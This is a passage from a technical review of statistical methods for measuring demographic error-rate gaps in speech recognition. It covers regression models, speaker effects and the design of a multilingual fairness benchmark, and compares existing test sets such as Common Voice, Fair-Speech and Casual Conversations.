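With two groups, step 2 discards the size of the gap. One gender gets 100 and the other 0, whether their error rates differ by a tenth of a point or by ten points. Women made 54% of the Fair-Speech recordings, so if the weights are the groups' shares of the recordings, every recogniser that does worse on men starts with 54 points for gender. Even a recogniser with no real gap would get about 50, because chance makes one group's error rate slightly higher.

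The size of the gap affects the score only through the p-value. The gender score stays at 54 when p = 0.06, but falls to 11 when p = 0.01 and to 1 when p = 0.001. P-values also depend on the amount of data, so the same gap would get a worse score on the full dataset than on a tenth of it. A recogniser can therefore look fairer because the test was too small to detect its gap.

Small groups have little influence on the score. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders made less than 4% of the recordings, so a recogniser that failed only on them and did equally well on everyone else would still score about 96 for ethnicity before any penalty.

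The last step lets accuracy offset unfairness. A recogniser with a WER of 10% and a fairness score of 60 gets 27.8 points, the same as one with a WER of 5% and a fairness score of 30. Rai and colleagues report that Whisper's medium model came first with 29.41, but readers cannot work out from that score alone which groups it served worst or how large the gaps were.

### Errors that come in clusters

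In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean. Recognition error counts vary more than that, because one misheard name can cause errors in the words around it and a repetition loop can add dozens of insertions at once. Under the Poisson model, a ten-word recording with an expected 0.5 errors has about a one in six billion chance of containing ten or more. Such recordings are much more common in practice, as testing Whisper on silence shows.

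The Qwen2-Audio results suggest how large this problem can be. The plain method and the regression without a speaker effect gave the same ratios, but on the log scale the plain method's intervals were about three times as wide on Test-Clean and twice as wide on Test-Other. If the bootstrap resampled single recordings, the variance of the errors was roughly nine times what was assumed in the regression on Test-Clean and four times on Test-Other.

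When errors cluster, a speaker effect partly keeps the interval for the gender comparison from being too narrow. The clusters make speakers' error rates look more different, which raises the estimate of σ and widens the interval around β. The speaker effect helps less with factors that vary between one person's recordings, such as noise, and their intervals can remain far too narrow.

Other distributions allow for more variation. The negative binomial adds a term to the variance that grows with the square of the mean. Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, used the Tweedie distribution, in which

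variance = φ × mean^*p*

The data determine φ, and *p* lies between 1 and 2. The study combined six collections of English speech to test whether errors increase with the distance between English and the speaker's first language. For Whisper's small model, the coefficient was 0.41, or about 50% more errors for each unit of distance. The regression had a random effect for the dataset but not for the speaker, so the coefficient's very small standard error, 0.016, was calculated as if recordings by the same person were independent. The same assumption caused the false alarms in Liu, Veliche and Peng's second simulation.

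Analysts can also check the intervals without choosing a distribution, by redrawing whole speakers and refitting the regression each time.

### What adjustment cannot fix

The speaker effect does not remove unrecorded confounds, because it assumes that personal differences average out to zero within each group. If the men in a test have worse microphones and the dataset doesn't record this, their average effect goes into β and looks like a gender gap. The same happens when the analyst leaves out a recorded factor, such as ethnicity in the gender regression on Fair-Speech.

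Regression also cannot separate traits that always occur together. Herron and colleagues point out that in Fair-Speech all native Mandarin speakers are Asian and almost all native Spanish speakers are Hispanic. A model that includes both ethnicity and first language will still produce a coefficient for each, but only by assuming that ethnicity has the same effect among native English speakers as among everyone else.

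Jimenez and Kern had a similar problem when they studied YouTube's Spanish captions. Their regression covered 278 speakers, but all five Puerto Rican speakers were women. A model that includes country and gender can predict an error rate for Puerto Rican men, but only by applying the gender gap from other countries.

Some covariates are consequences of being in a group. Women's voices are higher on average, so adding pitch to a regression makes the gender coefficient compare women and men with the same pitch, who are mostly women with unusually low voices and men with unusually high ones. If high pitch caused all of women's extra errors, the adjusted gap would be zero even though women got worse transcripts. A model with pitch can help explain a gap, but the estimate of the gap itself should come from a model without it.

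Loudness is harder to classify. In Jimenez and Kern's model with country alone, captions were significantly better for Puerto Rico and Peru than for Mexico, but neither difference was significant once they added loudness. The effect of loudness is part of the gap between countries if people in some countries speak more softly, but if recording levels differed, loudness is a confound and belongs in the model.

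In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang included gender as a control while studying dropped consonants and missing verbs, so their gender figures need the same care. If men leave out "is" and "are" more often, the regression counts the resulting errors towards the missing verbs, and the gender coefficient measures only the remaining gender difference.

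### When the gap differs between groups

The models so far fit a single gender gap for all speakers. The analyst can let the gap differ between groups by adding an interaction, which is an extra coefficient for a combination such as being both male and Black.

Whether a regression needs an interaction term can depend on whether it models differences or ratios. In the 2020 test of five commercial systems, the gender gap was 11 percentage points among Black speakers and 4 among white speakers. As ratios, the gaps were much closer, at 1.37 and 1.24. A regression on WER would need a large interaction between gender and race to fit these numbers, while a Poisson regression, which models ratios, would need only a small one.

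*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) re-analysed the results of these five systems. When it averaged each speaker's recordings first, separate effects of race and gender explained the error rates well, and adding an interaction between them did not improve the model. This weakens the evidence for a larger gender gap among Black speakers but doesn't rule out such a gap. If the error rates of the 73 Black and 42 white speakers have a standard deviation of 15 points, and half of each group are women, the 7-point difference between the two groups' gender gaps is 1.2 standard errors.

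Testing many interactions produces false positives. Mojarad and Tang ran 30 tests for an interaction between their two dialect features and found one with a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce one or two, and they treat the result as exploratory.

Interactions also change the meaning of the main gender coefficient. Kowal and Lee (2026) explain in *Priors and parameterizations for Bayesian regression with categorical variables and interactions* that statistical software normally chooses one group as the reference and measures the others against it. Suppose men have 30% more errors than women in Greek but the same number in English. The software reports a "gender effect" of zero if English is the reference and 30% if Greek is. Both versions make the same predictions, but a reader who looks only at the gender coefficient would draw different conclusions from them.

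The choice matters more if the model uses shrinkage, which pulls uncertain estimates towards a common value to reduce noise. With a reference group, shrinkage pulls them towards that group, which is often the dominant one. Kowal and Lee instead define the main effect as an average over all groups, weighted by their share of the data. Adding interactions then leaves the main effects almost unchanged. They applied the method to recognition errors from 124 speakers. In a multilingual dataset, though, a language with most of the recordings would dominate this average, so equal weights may be better.

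### A version for many languages

A multilingual model could give every language its own error rate and its own gender gap:

log(λ) = log(length) + α + γ × *w* + θ*x* + *r* + *s*

Here α is the language's general difficulty, *w* is 1 for women and 0 for men, γ is that language's gender gap, *r* is the speaker effect and *s* is an effect for each sentence in that language. Length can be measured in words for Spanish and characters for Japanese, because α absorbs the difference in units and γ compares women with men only within a language.

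The gaps themselves can be treated as random draws:

γ ~ Normal(average gap, τ)

τ is the standard deviation of the gaps across languages. If it is near zero, the gaps are about the same in every language, while a large τ means they depend on the language or something that varies with it. Estimating τ is more informative than counting the languages with a significant gap.

The model also makes estimates from small groups more cautious. Each language's estimate is approximately

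*k* × (its measured gap) + (1 − *k*) × (average gap), where *k* = τ² / (τ² + standard error²)

Suppose the average gap is zero, τ is 0.1 and σ is 0.4, and women have 35% more errors than men in both the English and the Yoruba parts of Common Voice. The English estimate, based on 2,262 men and 476 women, shrinks only slightly, to 33%. The Yoruba estimate, based on 14 men and 20 women, shrinks to 11%, because a 35% gap among so few people is probably largely due to chance.

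The regression needs terms for age, plus an interaction between age and gender if the gender gap changes with age. Few languages have enough speakers to estimate that interaction separately, so the model would have to share one estimate across languages or shrink each language's estimate strongly towards an average. Dialect is also a problem because, as Attanasio and colleagues note, it interacts with gender in how people speak. Their analysis had only gender labels.

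The gap also has to be divided between the language and the dataset:

γ = average gap + language's part + dataset's part

With one dataset per language, no model can separate the effect of the language from the effect of the recordings. The same problem arises with other effects. In Cheng and colleagues' study, a greater distance from English generally went with more errors, but in Fair-Speech it went with fewer. Their combined model had only one slope for all six datasets, so it could not capture this difference. For gender, the transcripts that Attanasio and colleagues published cover two or three datasets in each language, enough for a first estimate of how much of the variation in the gap comes from the language and how much from the recordings.

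## What would a sound multilingual benchmark look like, and how close are existing ones?

Regression can adjust only for variables the collectors recorded. A benchmark built to measure gender and age gaps would need less adjustment, because it would recruit comparable speakers and have them read the same sentences. No public test set does this in several languages.

### Designing the comparison

The organisers should first decide whether to measure the effect of the voice or the experience of users, because this determines what people say. The design below mainly measures the effect of the voice, and adds a smaller task in which people speak freely.

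The choice of languages can help separate the effect of a language from the effect of its recordings. Hindi and Marathi are a useful pair because they are related but had gender gaps in opposite directions on Fleurs. Two teams could each record both languages independently. If the two Hindi gaps differ as much as the Hindi and Marathi gaps do, the language is probably not the cause.

Native speakers should agree on the scoring rules before anyone sees a result. They have to decide whether to count errors by word or by character, which spellings to accept and whether to score fillers such as "um". That last choice can create a gender gap. Suppose men say "um" four times per 100 words and women twice, and the recogniser omits them all. If the reference transcript includes them, men's WER rises by about two points more than women's.

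Organisers of a sound benchmark recruit a fixed number of people for each combination of gender and age. *FairLENS* (2024), a test of speech recognition for law enforcement with more than 2,300 participants, aims for this kind of balance within combined groups. Asking for year of birth is better than asking for an age band, since analysts can form bands later but cannot split them. To learn about accent, organisers can ask where people grew up and which language they learned first.

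Some people speak both a standard variety and a dialect, so the effect of a dialect can be measured within one person. *The Effectiveness of Speech Modality Integration into LLMs* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) describes ManDi, a Chinese collection in which 36 speakers from six dialect regions each read the same material in Standard Mandarin and in their own dialect. Because the speaker is the same in both versions, a difference in errors cannot come from age, gender or vocal tract size.

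Every group should read the same sentences, newly written so that no recogniser has been trained on them. For the free-speech task, questions on a screen work better than an interviewer, whose speech has to be removed from the recordings. Chunxi Liu, Xiaohui Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition: Casual Conversations Dataset Transcriptions*, transcribed all 846 hours of Facebook's Casual Conversations, a set of videos of people answering questions, but had only 573 hours left after keeping just the main speaker's voice. The recogniser should also receive each answer whole, because Lin and colleagues warn that software for detecting when a speaker has finished can cut off people who pause in the middle.

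Speakers should all use the same type of microphone in a quiet room, or the organisers should at least note which device each speaker used and measure the noise. According to Lin and colleagues, telephone compression degrades women's speech more than men's. Organisers can test this without recruiting more speakers by passing the clean recordings through a telephone codec and transcribing both versions.

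Each speaker needs a random ID number that links their recordings, since the analysis depends on knowing who said what. The organisers should release a small sample and keep the rest off the internet so developers cannot train on it. Vendors of commercial recognisers still receive the audio during a test, so the organisers need either a contract that forbids vendors from keeping it or new recordings every year or two.

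The organisers should publish the planned comparisons before testing any recogniser. The results should include each group's error rate in each language, and the gap between groups with a confidence interval.

### A worked example

Suppose the benchmark has four age bands: 8–12, 13–17, 30–50, and 70 and over. Splitting each band into female and male speakers gives eight cells. Each cell has 100 people, half with the standard accent and half with one regional accent, so each language needs 800 speakers. Each of the two teams recruits half of every cell.

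The organisers write 400 sentences, all simple enough for an eight-year-old to read, and divide them into ten sets of 40. Ten people in every cell read each set, five with each accent. Everyone also answers ten questions in their own words.

read recordings = 800 × 40 = 32,000

free answers = 800 × 10 = 8,000

That makes 40,000 recordings per language. If each sentence takes 5.3 seconds to read, the average for English in Common Voice, the read sentences would total 47 hours. Answers of 15 seconds each would add another 33 hours.

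The precision depends on how much error rates vary. Assume, as before, a standard deviation of 5 points between speakers and 20 points between one person's recordings. Assume also that the sentence accounts for 60% of the variance between recordings. That part cancels out because every cell reads the same sentences, so the variance of one speaker's measured error rate is

5² + (0.4 × 20²) / 40 = 29

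The square root is 5.4 points. The table shows the smallest gap that the reading task would have an 80% chance of detecting, calculated with the sample-size formula.

| Comparison | Speakers | Detectable gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Female and male, all ages | 400 and 400 | 1.1 |
| Female and male, one team's recordings | 200 and 200 | 1.5 |
| One age band and another | 200 and 200 | 1.5 |
| Female and male in one age band | 100 and 100 | 2.1 |
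| Female and male in one age band, with one accent | 50 and 50 | 3.0 |
| Gender gap in one age band and in another | 100 in each of four cells | 3.0 |

If speakers' error rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, which Herron and colleagues considered reasonable for Fair-Speech, all these gaps would be nearly three times as large, and even this benchmark could miss a gender gap of two points.

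A fifth age band would add 200 speakers and 10,000 recordings per language, an increase of a quarter. A second regional accent, with 50 speakers in each cell, would add twice as many speakers and recordings. Each new language would need another 800 speakers and 40,000 recordings, along with its own sentences, scoring rules and transcribers, so ten languages would need 8,000 speakers in total.

Organisers short of money should reduce the number of sentences each speaker reads before reducing the number of speakers. Having each speaker read 20 sentences instead of 40 would save 16,000 recordings per language and make the smallest detectable gap only 7% larger. Halving the number of speakers would save 20,000 recordings but make that gap 41% larger.

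### How existing test sets compare

Only a few public test sets were made to compare groups of speakers. They include Casual Conversations, Fair-Speech, the Sonos voice-control set and the English *Artie Bias Corpus* (Meyer, Rauchenstein and colleagues, 2020), a selection of Common Voice recordings with transcripts that experts checked.

| Test set | Languages | Speakers | Gender and age labels | What people say | Speaker identities | Main gap |
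|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 289 | 7 in Mbum, 99,724 in English | Both, optional | Read sentences, mostly different ones | Yes | Most English speakers have no labels |
| Fleurs | 102 | About 10 in French | Gender | Up to three readings of each sentence | No | Too few speakers |
| VoxPopuli | 16 with transcripts | 21 in Lithuanian, 1,313 in English | Gender | Their own speeches | Yes | Only politicians |
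| Casual Conversations | English | 3,011 | Both | Answers in their own words | Yes | No accent or first language |
| Artie Bias Corpus | English | Some of Common Voice's | Both, plus accent | Read sentences | Through Common Voice | No children |
| Sonos | English | 1,038 | Both, plus dialect | Voice commands | Yes | One age band for 55 to 100 |
| Fair-Speech | English | 593 | Both, plus ethnicity and first language | Commands in their own words | Yes | Nobody under 18 or over 65 |
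| Jasmin | Dutch | 68 over 65 in the Netherlands | Both, plus region | Read texts and talk to a machine | Yes | No native speakers aged 17 to 64 |

The datasets that cover many languages have too few speakers or lack labels, and those with good labels cover only one language each. EdAcc, a collection of video calls between friends with many English accents, also covers only one language, and its speakers don't say the same sentences.

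Common Voice comes closest in size, with read speech in 289 languages as of December 2025, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* (2025). The English part alone has 5,531 self-described female speakers and 18,513 self-described male speakers, far more than the worked example needs. But only 22% of the English speakers state a gender and 23% an age, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026). Those who state a gender averaged 72 recordings each, compared with 13 for those who leave it blank, so the labelled speakers are mostly the keenest volunteers.

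Even there, only 431 English speakers say they are 70 or over. If half of them were women, that would be enough for the two oldest cells in the example, but few languages have as many volunteers as English.

The official test sets also make matched comparisons impossible. Ardila, Branson and colleagues (2019) explain in *Common Voice* that Mozilla removes repeated sentences from them, though the repeats remain in other files. The size of each test set comes from a power calculation with 99% confidence and a 1% margin of error. With those values, the usual formula for opinion polls gives exactly 16,403 recordings, the size of the current English test set. That formula treats every recording as independent and does not account for how many women, men or older people made them.

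Mozilla could fix much of this without building anything new, because its website chooses which sentence a volunteer sees. It could show the same few hundred sentences to everyone who has stated a gender and an age. Sentences already get repeated readings in some very small languages. In Mbum, a language of Cameroon, Mozilla Common Voice has 5,567 recordings of 923 sentences from only seven people, an average of six readings per sentence, compared with 1.5 in English.

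*VoxPopuli* (Wang, Rivière and colleagues, 2021) identifies its speakers, but they are politicians and could not be recruited for balance. It fills its test set with the people who have the least recorded speech until there are at least 20 speakers and enough audio. This includes more people, but it gives little speech per person and no control over gender. Like *Multilingual LibriSpeech*, it also discards passages where a recogniser's output differs too much from the transcript, in this case by more than 20% of characters.

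The paper reports that 14.8% of Lithuanian speakers and 56.8% of Finnish speakers are female. These percentages cannot come from headcounts. Lithuanian, for example, has 21 speakers, so three women would be 14.3% and four would be 19.0%. The percentages may be shares of speaking time, so an analyst should count the women before planning a gender comparison.

Casual Conversations has the most speakers of the English sets made for this purpose, and its results show why the missing labels matter. The best of Facebook's four models had a WER of 7.5% for women and 9.9% for men. The gender difference was significant for all four models, based on confidence intervals computed by resampling whole speakers. WER barely differed by age, at 8.4% for ages 18 to 30 and 8.6% for both 31 to 45 and 46 to 85. But the last band is so wide that it could hide a higher WER among the oldest speakers. If a tenth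 of its speech came from people over 65 with a WER three points higher, the band's average would rise by only 0.3 points.

Meta AI's *A new resource to help measure fairness in AI speech recognition systems* (2022) acknowledges that its dataset lacks labels for accent and first language, so nobody can check whether the men had stronger accents than the women. The dataset does have labels for skin tone, because the collectors made the videos to test computer vision. The transcripts keep every "um", so scoring with and without these sounds would show how much of the gap comes from hesitation.

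The Sonos recordings are clean and of similar quality for all speakers. But *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* leaves out the oldest age band, 55 to 100, because speakers in it may differ too much from one another. A study of ageing voices would need to divide those speakers into narrower bands.

### Newer collections

*ParlaSpeech 3.0* (2025) contains about 6,000 hours of speeches from the Croatian, Czech, Polish and Serbian parliaments, with detailed information about the speakers. Gender and age are unevenly distributed within and between parliaments. Its main value for measuring gaps is its overlap with VoxPopuli, which also covers Croatian, Czech and Polish. An analyst could compare the gender gap among national and European politicians speaking the same language, to test whether the gap is specific to the language or to one set of recordings.

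The collection also includes automatic labels for likely filled pauses. Researchers could use them to test whether men hesitate more than women in four Slavic languages, as Adda-Decker and Lamel found in English and French.

Mozilla now also collects spontaneous speech, and its 2026 releases include both read and spontaneous recordings in Afaan Oromo and Georgian. A language with both kinds of speech would allow the comparison that the benchmark's two tasks are meant for, if enough speakers state their gender and age. According to Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* of June 2026, about 25% of the read recordings and 40% of the spontaneous ones still await validation.

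### Recording children

Children have the highest error rates of any age group, but many collectors avoid recording them. Fair-Speech includes no children, and Herron and colleagues note that Meyer and colleagues deliberately left them out of the Artie Bias Corpus. One reason is that a child can be recognisable by voice even without a name, and is easier to identify when age, gender and home region are also given.

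Organisers could keep children's recordings on their own computers, run the recognisers there and publish only the error rates. This would keep the recordings out of training data, but it would exclude commercial systems that run only on the developer's servers, unless parents agreed to let the audio be sent there.

Having every speaker read the same sentences is harder with young children, who may read haltingly, so that error rates reflect reading skill as well as voice. Children can instead repeat each sentence after an adult, but they may copy the adult's rhythm. Recording some children both ways would show how much the method affects error rates.

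### Laws and categories

Herron and colleagues note that some countries forbid analysis by ethnic minority, and cite France's data protection law of 1978. This may matter less than it seems for speech recognition, because researchers can instead record region and first language, which describe how someone speaks more directly than ethnicity does. But without data on ethnicity, a benchmark could not show whether an ethnic minority gets worse transcripts than its neighbours.

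Laws on voice recordings can also affect who takes part. Fair-Speech excludes people in Illinois, Washington and Texas, according to the page for Meta AI's *speech fairness dataset*. Meta gives no reason, but all three states regulate the commercial use of biometric identifiers such as voiceprints. These states have about 15% of the US population, and leaving out Texas excludes many speakers with southern accents.

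Many labels make sense in only one country. The income bands in Fair-Speech are in US dollars, and its seven ethnic groups follow American usage. Even within one country, a label can be too broad. Herron and colleagues point out that the "Asian" accent group in the Sonos data combines speakers from South and East Asia. "Native speaker" is also hard to define where children grow up with several languages.

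It is therefore safer to define accent groups separately in each language and compare only the gender and age gaps between languages. Some gender categories are also too small to give a reliable error rate. Common Voice's English part has only 17 speakers who chose "non-binary" and 11 who chose "transgender". Veliche and colleagues left non-binary people out of Fair-Speech for the same reason. Designers who want to include non-binary people in a benchmark must recruit them separately, since a sample of the general population will contain very few.

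### Small languages

Many languages will never have 800 suitable volunteers. The Mozilla Common Voice collection of spontaneous speech in 21 languages has 14 speakers of Gheg Albanian. Recruitment is the problem there, because millions of people speak this northern variety, but an endangered language may have no one else to recruit.

If a benchmark has three women and four men for a language, as it might for Mbum, and error rates vary between speakers with a standard deviation of 5 points, a study would usually miss a gender gap of less than about 11 points. More sentences from the same speakers would not help much, and an estimate from a multilingual regression would mostly reflect the other languages.

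For such a language, each person's error rate is the useful result, because it shows whether the recogniser works for anyone. But publishing these rates raises a privacy problem, because neighbours in a small community may recognise "a woman over 70". The organisers could ask speakers which details they agree to publish, and leave out age or gender where the group is tiny.

### Finding badly served speakers without labels

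In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) at Amazon used an approach that needs no demographic labels. They grouped users of Amazon's voice assistant by how similar they sounded, then looked for the groups whose speech the recogniser transcribed least accurately.

They took the start of each recording, when the user says the assistant's wake word, and turned it into a list of numbers representing the voice. They averaged these lists for each speaker and used a clustering program to sort the speakers into 50 groups. Then they ranked the groups by the recogniser's confidence in its transcripts, which needs no human transcription and so can cover a huge number of recordings. The 10% of groups with the lowest confidence became the "bottom cohort".

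On transcribed recordings, the bottom cohort's WER was about 65% higher than everyone else's. The researchers compared this cohort with groups based on US postcodes where at least 75% of residents belonged to one census category. The category with the largest difference in confidence had a WER 42% above the rest, but it covered only 0.8% of the data. The cohort found by the voice method included many more people.

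The two figures come from different recordings, and postcodes separate the groups only roughly. A classifier the researchers trained to recognise speech from the bottom postcodes assigned only 40% of the recordings from those postcodes to that group. If the other 60% had the same error rate as the rest of the country, the speakers with distinctive speech would have about twice that rate, so a postcode average can understate a gap by more than half.

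Human transcribers also found the bottom cohort's speech harder. Two randomly chosen transcribers disagreed on 26.7% of its recordings, compared with 20.0% for the others. Some of the recogniser's extra errors may therefore come from difficult audio or faulty reference transcripts.

The method cannot show who the badly served speakers are. Dheram and colleagues analysed nothing about these speakers except how well the recogniser did on their speech. The group could contain many older people, many with the same accent, or many who stand far from the device, since software that compares voices can also respond to differences in the room and microphone. Amazon could find out by inviting a random sample from each cluster to state their age, gender and first language.

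Ranking by confidence also makes a cluster look well served if the recogniser assigns high confidence to wrong transcripts of its voices. Transcribing a few recordings from every cluster would catch these errors.

The 65% is also not directly comparable to a gender gap. The method searches 50 clusters for the worst, so it should find larger differences than a comparison between two groups chosen in advance. It can also miss a small gap that affects all women, because they would be spread over many clusters, each with an error rate only slightly above average. Measuring that gap still requires knowing which speakers are women.
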